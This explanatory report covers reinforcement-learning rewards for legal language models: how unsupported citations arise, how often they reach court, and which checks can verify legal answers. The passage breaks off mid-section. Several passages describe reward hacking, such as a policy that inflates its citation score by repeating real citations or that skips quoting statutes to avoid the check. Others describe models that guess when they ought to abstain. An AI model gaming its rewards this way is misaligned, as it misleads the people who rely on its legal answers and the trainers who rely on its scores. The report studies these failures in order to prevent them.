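# Reinforcement learning for legal text: penalising unsupported claims and rewarding valid reasoning

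## How a language model is trained on rewards, and what makes a legal claim unsupported

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, the behaviour is writing. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring rule gives each answer a number, and the training program adjusts the model to write more answers like those that scored well. Researchers have recently tried this on legal text. Early examples include models for Chinese criminal law and Thai commercial law.

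Legal text is hard to score because legal statements need support. A lawyer who states a rule cites an authority for it, meaning the statute, regulation or court decision that makes the rule law. Language models write fluent legal prose, but some of the authorities they cite are wrong or don't exist. Legal rewards are meant to subtract points for such claims and add points for valid reasoning. Whether that can work depends on how training uses the score and which faults the score has to reflect.

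### From a question to an update

A language model produces text in tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program draws one. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever picks the next action.

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LexPro-1.0 Technical Report*, describe a model for Chinese criminal law that went through this stage first. The training program minimises a sum over all the tokens of the example answers:

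loss = −Σ log P(correct next token | question, answer so far)

A token that the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The model learns vocabulary, form and a good deal of law this way. But the sum doesn't weight tokens by legal importance, so a wrong section number can add as little to it as an unexpected conjunction. The model is also trained only on good answers, so this stage does not penalise the bad citations it would write on its own.

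Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues, 2025) describes training small models, with seven billion parameters, in this way. Each training prompt held a question and about ten sections of Thai law, and the model wrote ten answers to it. A reward function, which is any rule or model that turns an answer into a number, gave each answer points for following the required format, citing only sections in the prompt, citing the right ones and, in one version, being close in meaning to a reference answer. The program then used these scores to update the model. A single graphics processor could handle one pass through the training set.

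Both teams used Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which Chen and colleagues credit to Shao and colleagues (2024). Older methods train a second model, the critic, to estimate how well the policy ought to do on a given question. A critic is usually as large as the policy, so it adds a lot to the cost. GRPO does without one and compares each answer with the others in its group. If the answers score r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

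Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1, which leaves differences of +1, 0, 0 and −1. Their squares average 0.5, and the square root of that, about 0.71, is the standard deviation. Dividing gives advantages of roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and the middle two exert no push at all. (Software that divides the squares by three instead of four gets 1.22. The direction is the same.)

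If all four answers score 1, every difference is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) This happens whether the four answers are all excellent or all cite invented cases. A legal reward therefore has to distinguish between the answers that the policy actually produces for the same question.

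Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. Scores of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 give the leading answer an advantage of +1.73, more than the leader received in the earlier example, where the scores were spread over two points. If the 0.1 came from tidy formatting, the update strongly reinforces that formatting and everything else in the answer, including false citations, because the advantage applies to the whole answer. Training discourages an invented case only to the extent that answers containing it tend to score below the other answers in their group.

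Two brakes limit each update. For every answer the program computes a ratio ρ, the probability of the answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO then maximises the group's average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

minus a penalty for drift. The clip function holds ρ inside a band. With ε at 0.2, for example, a good answer earns nothing further once it has become 20% more likely, and a bad one nothing further once it has become 20% less likely.

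The drift penalty is β × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL is the average of ln(policy probability / reference probability) over text that the policy writes. If the reference model split two continuations evenly and the policy now splits them 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. Trainers choose β. A large value keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small one leaves more room for reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. The penalty measures only distance from the reference model, so if that model invents cases, the penalty pulls the policy back towards doing the same.

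### Ways a legal claim can lack support

An unsupported claim is a statement of law or fact that the cited authority, the case record or the supplied documents do not bear out. It can still be true, as when a sentence states the law correctly but cites a case about something else.

In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) treat support as a relation between a claim, an authority and a legal context. They require the authority to exist, support the claim, apply in that context, be current on the relevant date, and have the legal status the writer claims for it. A dissenting opinion fails the last requirement if the writer presents it as binding law.

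The crudest kind of unsupported claim cites an authority that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions on such filings, the lawyers first stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

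Some invented citations pair a real volume and page number with the wrong case name. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that volume and page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A check that looked up only the numbers would accept the citation.

A real authority may also fail to support the writer's claim. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a Pennsylvania defamation suit, a lawyer cited a real decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a rule about identifying the exact defamatory words. Liu and colleagues note that the decision contains no such rule. Taranukhin and Shwartz give a harder example, in which a user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An answer of "yes" could cite a real federal rule on appeal deadlines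 that sets 30 days, but the next paragraph of that rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, argues that this sort of misattribution can be more dangerous than a fabricated case, which is exposed as soon as someone looks it up. Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, which sells the research service Westlaw, and gives no error rate for its product, but the argument still holds.

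Misquotation puts words between quotation marks that the source does not contain. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software*, the plaintiff quoted a sentence about the power of courts "to police themselves" from the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO*, but that sentence appears nowhere in the decision. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, opposing counsel complained of fabricated quotations, and the lawyers responsible filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). A reward that penalised only false quotations would push a policy towards the same fix.

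A legal claim can also rely on law that is out of date or from the wrong jurisdiction. A memorandum that cited *Roe v. Wade* today for a federal constitutional right to abortion would cite a real case accurately but still be wrong, because the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022. Expired rules are easy to mistake for current ones because legislatures often leave them in the code. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) found that a research tool had presented a formula covering only benefit years begun before October 2000 as Michigan's method for computing unemployment benefits. In two other answers, the tool cited the wrong state's statute.

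Facts need support as well. If a draft states that a tenant gave written notice on 3 March, but the file holds only an undated text message, the claim has no basis, even if every statute in the draft is right. Charlotin logs these faults separately. The entry for *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, a 2023 Maine case, lists one misrepresented exhibit or submission and two invented decisions.

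These faults require very different checks. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) suggests a database lookup to catch fake citations and a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, to catch citations to overturned decisions. For a misstated case, the only check Hicks offers is to read the case carefully.

### How often the errors reach court

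*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's count stood at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Charlotin generally includes a case only where the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so the count leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, though Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate tracker in Britain reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

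Fewer new cases are being recorded. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. In June, Liu and colleagues still described steady growth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and does not regard hallucinations as a major problem overall. That may be true of invented cases, but it is less clear for subtler faults, which a busy court is more likely to miss. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) used the same database when it held 2,203 matters and found that in 933 of them (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

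Court cases also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Measuring one requires testing the models. In an early study, Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots about federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites these figures but notes how much models have improved since.

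Liu and colleagues later gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. The rate was around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, from late 2025. Several generations of models have appeared since then. The measure leaves out real cases cited for the wrong point, so the full rate of faulty citations is at least this high.

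### Why retrieval leaves errors behind

Legal research products try to keep the model from inventing material by using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The program searches a database of statutes and decisions for passages that match the question, puts them into the model's prompt, and has the model answer from them. This helps with fake cases because the model can copy a citation from a real document.

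Retrieval does not make the answers reliable. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers, a lower rate than GPT-4's without retrieval. Those products have since changed, but beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that in April 2026 a US appeals court, in *United States v. Farris*, found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

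Newer tests give mixed results. Afane and colleagues tested the fifty-state survey features of Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. In July 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT on 200 American legal research questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers blind, and accuracy ranged from 78% to 81%. On a weighted score that also counted the quality of sources, the four products scored 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources and about the same on accuracy.

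Much of the gap between the studies probably comes from the questions they used. Fifty-state surveys are hard, and every participant in the Vals AI test fell short in some way on the one such question it included. Westlaw AI also accepted only 300 characters of input, which forced Afane and colleagues to cut the context. Their answer key, compiled by government lawyers, had gaps too, and they corrected it fully only for STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build. In a sample of 47 of Westlaw AI's apparent false positives, 5 were correct. If that share held throughout, correcting them would add about four points to its accuracy. A full correction might lower Lexis+ AI's score, since some of its wrong "no" answers would have matched the gaps in the key. The figures for the two commercial tools are therefore rough, but neither would be good after any plausible correction.

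Retrieval sometimes misses the relevant law. Lexis+ AI answered "yes" to only 29% of the questions for which the answer key had "yes". When the testers asked about three states at a time instead of fifty, 12 of its 24 answers changed.

In other cases the search finds something related and the model misreads it. When asked which states may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, Westlaw AI wrongly named 20, in some cases because it treated a statute on child-support deductions as one on food stamps. A model may also have the right text in its prompt and not use it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues say they turned to reinforcement learning partly because existing systems often fail to cite the relevant Thai law even when the prompt contains it.

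Demir tested how models respond when the correct legal authority is missing. Each item in the test, CaseHOLD, shows a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, and the model has to pick the correct holding (a statement of what the cited case decided) from five candidates. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the right answer. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. They were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest current models may well do better. Demir's explanation, from earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, is that ordinary training and testing reward guessing. If a right answer earns a point, and a wrong answer and an admission of doubt both earn nothing, a model that always guesses can never score worse than one that abstains.

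## What can and cannot be specified as correct in a legal answer

To reward right answers and penalise guesses, a training program must be able to tell them apart. In mathematics this is often easy, because the program can extract the final number and compare it with the known answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this method is brittle, since a correct answer in an unexpected format may be marked wrong. The reward can be imperfect, but it must be reliable enough that a policy with a higher score does the real task better.

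*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other kinds of work that suit automatic checking, including formal proofs, factual questions with answers in a database, and computer code, which a program can run against tests. The remaining danger is reward hacking, such as writing code that works only on the test cases.

Some parts of a legal answer can be checked this way. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose training legal models against a formal checker like the ones mathematicians use. They acknowledge, however, that mathematicians can prove or disprove most of the statements they work on, while lawyers often face competing interpretations with no proof either way.

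### A dispute about a deposit

In an invented case, section 12 of a tenancy statute requires a landlord to return the tenant's deposit within 30 days of the end of the tenancy. Section 13 doubles the debt if the landlord is late, unless there was a "reasonable excuse". A landlord who was in hospital returned a deposit of 1,000 after 45 days. The tenant asks whether the landlord owes anything more.

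A model might answer that the landlord missed the deadline in section 12 by 15 days, that section 13 raises the debt to 2,000, and that the landlord has paid only half of it. It might add that the hospital stay was no excuse, because the landlord could have paid by phone, so the landlord still owes 1,000.

A database can show whether section 12 exists and, if it keeps old versions, whether the section was in force when the tenancy ended. Arithmetic confirms that 45 exceeds 30 and that 2,000 minus 1,000 leaves 1,000. A checker has to compare the answer with the text of section 13 to find out whether the section doubles the debt and has an exception. The 45 days and the hospital stay are facts about the case, so the checker has to compare them with the file, perhaps with a bank statement and a discharge letter.

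Whether the hospital stay was a reasonable excuse depends on how ill the landlord was, how long the stay lasted, whether someone else could have made the payment, and what section 13 is for, so it cannot be looked up. Lawyers say that words like "reasonable" have an open texture, meaning that some facts clearly fit the word, some clearly don't, and the law has not settled the rest.

Even the arithmetic depends on legal choices, so a calculator can confirm the sum but not the reading of the statute behind it. One choice is whether the day the tenancy ended counts as day one. German law generally leaves out the day of the triggering event, and it moves a deadline that falls on a weekend or public holiday to the next working day. These rules could decide the case of a landlord who paid on day 31, though not of one who paid on day 45. The figure of 2,000 also assumes that section 13 doubles the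 debt the moment the deadline passes. A landlord's lawyer might argue that the payment on day 45 left no debt to double. This example assumes that the courts have rejected that argument.

Heydari and Leowald call questions that allow only one reading "bound determinations". Their examples include deadlines, tax computations and eligibility rules. For open-textured questions, they would check only the structure of the argument. In the deposit case, such a check could penalise an answer that moved directly from "45 days" to "2,000" without considering an excuse, but it could not assess whether the excuse was good.

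It is hard to say how much legal work is checkable. Heydari and Leowald cite a figure from an Oregon lawyers' liability fund that missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims. Deadlines therefore matter, but some of those lawyers presumably knew the date and forgot it, so a correct calculation would not have helped them. The figure is also weak evidence of how much of a typical legal answer a program could calculate.

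### Court decisions as labels

One way around the problem is to use the decisions that courts publish in large numbers. A trainer could give the policy the facts of a past case and award a point if it predicts who won. Researchers call this task legal judgment prediction. The winner serves as the label, which is the answer that the program treats as correct.

But a court decides on the evidence before it, and a landlord who lost the discharge letter might lose the case for lack of proof. If the prompt states as fact that the landlord was in hospital, a policy that accepts the excuse will then get no point, even if its legal reasoning is sound. Judges also have discretion. *The Judge Variable* (2025) criticises prediction research for treating a statistically uniform outcome as the correct application of the law, and cites a 2020 study by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling that predicted outcomes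 with significant accuracy from factors outside the law. If two judges decide the deposit case differently and both decisions are in the training data, the policy is rewarded for opposite answers on the same facts.

Many disputes also end before the highest possible court has seen them. A settled case has no judgment, and when the loser doesn't appeal, nobody knows what an appeal would have changed. At the European Court of Human Rights, seven-judge Chambers decide most cases, and a few go to a 17-judge Grand Chamber, which can reach a different result. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) tested how much this matters by training models to predict violations of the right to a fair trial. They treated the Grand Chamber's decisions as the truth and tried nine ways of handling the Chamber cases, such as keeping the Chamber's result, leaving the cases out, or counting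 a violation if even one judge had voted for it.

For one case, the average prediction ranged from 0.02 to 0.93, depending on the method. Steging and Zbiegień picked that case as an illustration, and all their models predicted poorly, so part of that range may come from unstable models. The overall scores are more informative. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, models trained on the Chamber results as they stood scored about 14 on later Chamber cases and about −5 on cases from the Grand Chamber, the higher panel. The Grand Chamber test set had only 34 cases, so −5 is not reliably different from zero, but there is no sign that learning to match the Chamber taught the models to match the Grand Chamber.

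Taking the facts in the prompt from the judgment is also a problem, because a judge writes them up after reaching a decision and tends to select and phrase them to support it. Some researchers have even left the verdict in the input. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, which found that only 12 did.

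Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the subtler kind of leak on 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Their models were given a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model had written under instructions to leave out the outcome. From 5,000 three-word phrases in these texts, the researchers flagged 200 that seemed to give the result away, such as "claimant failed to". A simple classifier given only those 200 phrases scored 56 out of 100 on a measure that weights wins, losses and other outcomes equally, and 62 when given all 5,000. Two employment law experts who read the same summaries scored about 51.

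The list of giveaway phrases was rough. A language model compiled it, and a law professor agreed with the model on only 53% of a sample of 30 phrases. One of the phrases, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of an ordinary wage claim. When Watson and colleagues removed all 200 phrases and retrained the classifier, it still scored almost 62, so it could do well without them. The danger for reinforcement learning is that a reward based on the outcome gives a model as much credit for spotting "failed to" as for applying employment law.

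The deposit case has only two outcomes, so a policy that guesses will be right about half the time. An answer that misstates the deadline in section 12 as 14 days still reaches the correct total of 1,000, so a reward based only on the total will reinforce the false deadline. If the court rejected the excuse, a careful answer that accepted it will score below a careless one that did not.

### Several good answers to one question

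Lawyers on both sides of the deposit case could write a valid argument. The landlord's lawyer would say that section 13 excuses people who could not reasonably have paid on time, and that a patient recovering from surgery is one of them. The tenant's lawyer would reply that a bank transfer takes two minutes and that the landlord had 30 days to make it. Both arguments apply a rule to facts to reach a conclusion, and neither misstates the law. A reward for similarity in meaning to a reference answer, like the one Akarajaradwong and colleagues tried on Thai law, would favour whichever side the reference took.

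A reward can score an answer on which issues it addresses, without deciding which side should win. Researchers in Korea have built a dataset for this purpose that breaks judgments down into trees of disputed issues. Another option is to specify what a bad answer looks like. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 256 criminal cases from 18 countries, each with three judgments written by lawyers. One gives the recorded judgment, one applies the statute rigidly and ignores the circumstances, and one uses discretion with no basis in the law. In the deposit case, a rigid answer would double the debt because 45 exceeds 30 and never mention the hospital. An ungrounded answer would excuse the landlord for seeming honest. Both answers are bad whether or not the excuse succeeds, so a reward can penalise them without deciding that question. However, the good example in each set is the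 recorded judgment, so it includes any fault in the court's decision.

What counts as good also depends on the kind of document. A brief argues for one side, so a reward should not penalise it for favouring the client. A neutral opinion written to advise a client should give both sides' arguments and an honest estimate of which is likely to win. A judgment has to decide the case, and its reasons should answer the losing side's best points.

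An advocate also has a duty of candour to the court. Under Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, a lawyer must disclose directly adverse authority that they know of from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side has not. Suppose a binding decision had held that a short hospital stay is no excuse. The landlord's brief would have to cite it and then try to distinguish it, perhaps by arguing that this stay was longer. A reward that gave points only for authorities supporting the conclusion would teach the policy to leave that decision out.

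The correct rule also depends on place and date, and it may be one that has since been replaced. If the legislature cut the deadline from 60 days to 30 last year but kept the old deadline for tenancies that ended before the change, a landlord who took 45 days after one of those tenancies ended was on time. The checker therefore needs to know where the property is and when the tenancy ended.

### Do hard cases have right answers?

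Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether a question like the hospital excuse has a correct answer. The dispute affects whether a trainer should score the conclusion or only the reasoning.

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, gave the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart said that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases around it. Logic can show that the rule bans a toy car if a toy car is a vehicle, but it cannot show that a toy car is a vehicle, so someone has to decide. Hart thought that such a decision could still be rational, and that one decision is better than another according to some idea of what the law ought to be.

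On this view, a reward can specify the correct answer in core cases. A landlord who forgot has no excuse, and one who was in a coma throughout surely has one. For an ordinary hospital stay, the reward should give credit for recognising that there is a choice and for giving reasons connected to the purpose of section 13, whichever result the answer reaches. Hart also criticised judges who treat a few features of the standard case as always decisive. If "vehicle" meant anything self-propelled that runs on land and can carry a person, the park rule would ban an electric toy car and allow bicycles. A scoring rule that accepted every hospital stay of more than seven days as an excuse would make the same mistake.

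Even the core may be less settled than Hart supposed. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, discusses a reply by Lon Fuller, who imagined a working truck used as a war memorial in the park. A truck is ordinarily a vehicle, but Fuller doubted that anyone could tell whether the rule covered this one without asking what the rule was for. The deposit deadline could raise the same doubt. If a landlord sent the money on day 20 and it bounced because the tenant had given the wrong account number, a program that compares dates would report a late payment, but many lawyers would hesitate to apply section 13.

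Dworkin held that hard cases usually have right answers. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid, and a contract that Tom and Tim signed on a Sunday. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday makes the contract sacrilegious. Dworkin pointed out that lawyers treat a contract as either valid or not valid. A judge has a duty to enforce a valid contract and a duty not to enforce an invalid one on contractual grounds. Disagreement about whether the contract is valid doesn't prove that neither answer is true, just as Richard III either murdered the princes in the Tower or didn't, even though people disagree about it.

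Dworkin allowed that some questions might have no right answer, but argued that they would be very rare in a mature legal system. He also accepted that the law sometimes gives a judge a real choice, as when a statute sets a sentence of three to five years. A program can reject a sentence of six years under that statute, but it can't determine that four years is right.

If Dworkin was right, one answer about the hospital excuse is better than the other, so a reward that ignores the conclusion leaves out something that matters. But his argument gives a trainer no way to find out which answer is better. The practical difference between Hart and Dworkin is therefore fairly small and mostly concerns how a reward should treat doubt. Calling the outcome uncertain is acceptable on both views. Claiming that the law provides no answer could be right on Hart's view but is almost always wrong on Dworkin's.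 A cautious trainer would reward well-placed uncertainty and give no extra credit for claiming that the law provides no answer.

John Horty's theory of precedent offers something closer to a test. In it, an earlier decision binds later courts through its ranking of the reasons on each side. Heydari and Leowald explain this with Hart's rule against vehicles in the park. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. That decision ranks danger above recreation. A motorised scooter raises the same two reasons, so the next court has to call it a vehicle. A child's tricycle raises only the recreational reason, so the court must not call it a vehicle. An ambulance raises a reason no court has weighed, its emergency function, so the court may decide either way, and its decision then adds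 to the ranking.

The same method works for the deposit. Suppose a court once excused a landlord who was too ill to manage money, even though the tenant badly needed the deposit. If a landlord in a later case was equally ill, and the tenant's need is again the only reason against excusing the landlord, the court has to accept the excuse. If the later landlord also had an agent who handled payments, the earlier decision doesn't settle the matter. A reward could penalise conclusions that precedent rules out and allow either conclusion where precedent leaves the court free to choose.

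To build such a reward, someone would have to read the earlier decisions, list the reasons in each, and decide when two reasons are the same. Precedents can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) uses a simpler principle, that a new case must be decided the same way as an old one if it is at least as strong for the side that won the old one, and gives an example in which one precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff and another for the defendant. The facts alone don't settle such a case, so a reward should penalise neither result unless one precedent outranks or has replaced the other.

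Heydari and Leowald expect the unsettled area to shrink as precedents accumulate. That is plausible for common questions, but one of their own examples shows the risk of treating a question as settled. In *Stewart v. Dutra Construction*, a federal appeals court relied on one of its precedents to hold that a dredge was not a vessel, but in 2005 the Supreme Court held that it was. A reward based on the appeals court's precedents would have penalised the answer that turned out to be right. The theory also fits common-law countries best. Some of the early training experiments used law from China and Thailand, where courts generally do not treat precedent as binding in the same way.

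### Which check fits which requirement

The table below lists what a good answer to the deposit question needs, the strongest check available for each requirement, and what that check can miss. Some checks need a lot of preparation. For example, testing a chain of reasoning formally requires first translating the statute into code.

| Requirement | In the deposit case | Strongest available check | What the check can miss |
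|---|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | There is a section 12 | Database lookup | Whether the section supports the claim |
| The authority applies at that place and time | Section 12 covered this tenancy | Dated database of statutes; citator for court decisions | Special rules for older tenancies |
| The source supports the claim | Section 13 doubles the debt and has an exception | Exact match for quotations; entailment check for paraphrases | Exceptions elsewhere in the statute |
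| The facts match the file | 45 days; a hospital stay | Comparison with the documents | False or missing documents |
| The sums are right | 15 days late; 1,000 still due if there is no excuse | A program that does the calculation | A wrong reading of the rule |
| The answer covers the necessary issues | It considers whether there was an excuse | A lawyer's list of issues | Whether the discussion is any good |
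| The conclusion follows from the premises | Late, with no excuse, so the debt doubles | Formal checker working on a coded version of the rules | False premises; errors in the code |
| The conclusion respects precedent | It treats like illnesses alike | Comparison with binding decisions, using reasons that lawyers have listed | New reasons; later overruling |
| A brief discloses adverse authority | It cites the decision on short hospital stays | Search for contrary binding decisions, then a check that the brief cites them | Decisions that the search does not find |
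| The answer applies an open-textured term well | It gives good reasons for accepting or rejecting the excuse | Lawyers, or a model grader tested against them, using written criteria | Shared bias; reasonable disagreement |
| The prediction of who wins is right | The court orders another 1,000, or nothing | The court's decision, as weak evidence | Gaps in the evidence; discretion; a different result on appeal |

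## Rewards that check citations

Citations are among the easiest parts of a legal answer for a program to check, because they are short, follow a standard form and point to a stored document. The weakest check tests only the form. A stricter one tests whether the cited source is among the documents in the prompt. Even stricter checks look up the citation in a database of real law or compare it with the authorities that the answer ought to cite.

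### Form and supplied documents

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, used a check on citation format as one of several rewards for models of Chinese law. An answer scored 1 if it cited at least one statute and all its statute citations had the standard form, and 0 otherwise. This reward trains the policy to write citations that other programs can read. In the deposit case, though, an answer that cited only a non-existent section 99 would still score 1 if the citation were correctly formatted.

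*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a policy with a reward that favoured citations, and the average number of citation patterns per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. An extraction program found 12 case names in 84 test answers, and all 12 passed the check on form. Five were *Boxx v. Long*, which the policy had probably memorised. Another was *Bowers v. Hardy*, which looks like a garbled *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a Supreme Court decision from 1986. *Shoe v. Washington* may be the real *International Shoe Co. v. Washington*, if the extraction program dropped the first words. Determining which of these are errors requires the full answers and a case database. The program also missed "17 U.S.C. § 512", a real section of American copyright law, because the citation had no year.

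Comparing an answer's citations with the prompt catches invented sources without a legal database. In the Thai study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, each section of law in the prompt had an identifying number, and the policy listed the numbers of the sections it relied on in a separate block at the end of its answer. A program only had to check whether each number was in the prompt.

This check is only as reliable as the search that retrieved the sections in the prompt. If the search missed section 13, the policy would lose points for citing it correctly. If the search returned a repealed version of section 12, the policy would not be penalised for citing it. A program that checks only the final block will also miss any made-up section that the policy cites in the body of its answer.

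### Existence in a legal database

A database lookup can test citations that the policy writes from memory. For this purpose, Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, defined the non-hallucinated statute rate:

rate = statutes with the right name, number and text / all statutes in the answer

The program extracts each statute's name, number and text from the answer. It converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses that to find the closest statute in a database. It then checks that the statute numbers are the same, the name is one of the accepted names for that law, and the wording matches.

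If an answer to the deposit question quotes the 30-day rule word for word but calls it section 21, the citation fails because the closest statute in the database is section 12. A citation with the right number but a loose paraphrase also fails. Hu and colleagues wanted this strictness because users of legal models often prefer to have statutes recited verbatim. The 2025 paper's rule, as stated, requires the whole official text to appear in the answer, so even an accurate extract would fail. The 2026 paper instead accepts any extract that occurs in the official text, which suits legal writing better because lawyers usually quote only the words they need.

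This check does not test relevance, so a real statute on road safety would pass in an answer about inheritance. Hu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4-turbo score relevance, and the truth of the legal advice, separately. When a language model extracted the citations, it was told to ignore any that gave a name and number but no text, so a policy could also avoid the check by not quoting the statute.

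Three lawyers reviewed 100 answers, and the automatic check agreed with their majority view 98% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because most of the models in the study got fewer than 30% of their statutes right. A checker that called every statute false would probably have agreed with the lawyers quite often.

In 2025, Hu and colleagues used the rate to choose examples for preference training rather than as a reward. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. GPT-4-turbo wrote about 16,000 preferred answers using a database of real statutes. The researchers trained a model on these answers with supervised fine-tuning, then had it answer the training questions itself. If its answer contained no false statutes and was close enough in meaning to the preferred one, they dropped the question from that round. Otherwise, the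 model's answer became the rejected half of a pair. They did this three times, so the remaining questions were increasingly those the model answered poorly.

In each round, the training program minimised a loss with two parts:

loss = −h × (average log-probability per token of the preferred answer) − log σ(β × [ln(P(w)/P₀(w)) − ln(P(l)/P₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, and P and P₀ are probabilities under the model in training and the model from the previous round. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The second part, known as direct preference optimisation, shrinks as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The model can shrink it just by making the rejected answer less likely, without learning the statute. The first part therefore trains the model to imitate the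 preferred answer, with a weight h that depends on the false statutes in the rejected one.

The test had 1,988 questions on Chinese civil and criminal law. GLM4, a nine-billion-parameter model, started with a non-hallucinated statute rate of 6.5%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 26.9%, and the preference training raised it to 38.4%, compared with 28.7% for plain direct preference optimisation. The method helped a second model, Qwen2, less, raising its rate from 24.2% after fine-tuning to 27.4%, slightly below the 28.5% that a rival method achieved. Even the best model got more than 60% of its statutes wrong by this measure, though reciting statutes from memory is much harder than copying them from a prompt.

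In 2026, Hu and colleagues used the rate as a reward. The reward was the share of citations in the policy's reasoning that passed the check, or 0 if it cited no statutes. They found that a policy could raise this share by repeating real citations.

For American case law, a checker can use CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. Liu and colleagues used it to detect false citations, not for training. Their checker first looked up the volume, reporter and page. If that failed, it searched by name or by a shortened citation, and then on the open web. The extra steps are necessary because the lookup can fail for a real case if CourtListener lacks it or has "F2d" where the brief has "F.2d".

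### Matching the expected authorities

A lookup cannot tell whether an answer cites the right law for the question. For that, the trainer needs a list of the authorities that a good answer would cite. Precision is the share of the cited authorities that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the answer cites. Citation F1 combines them:

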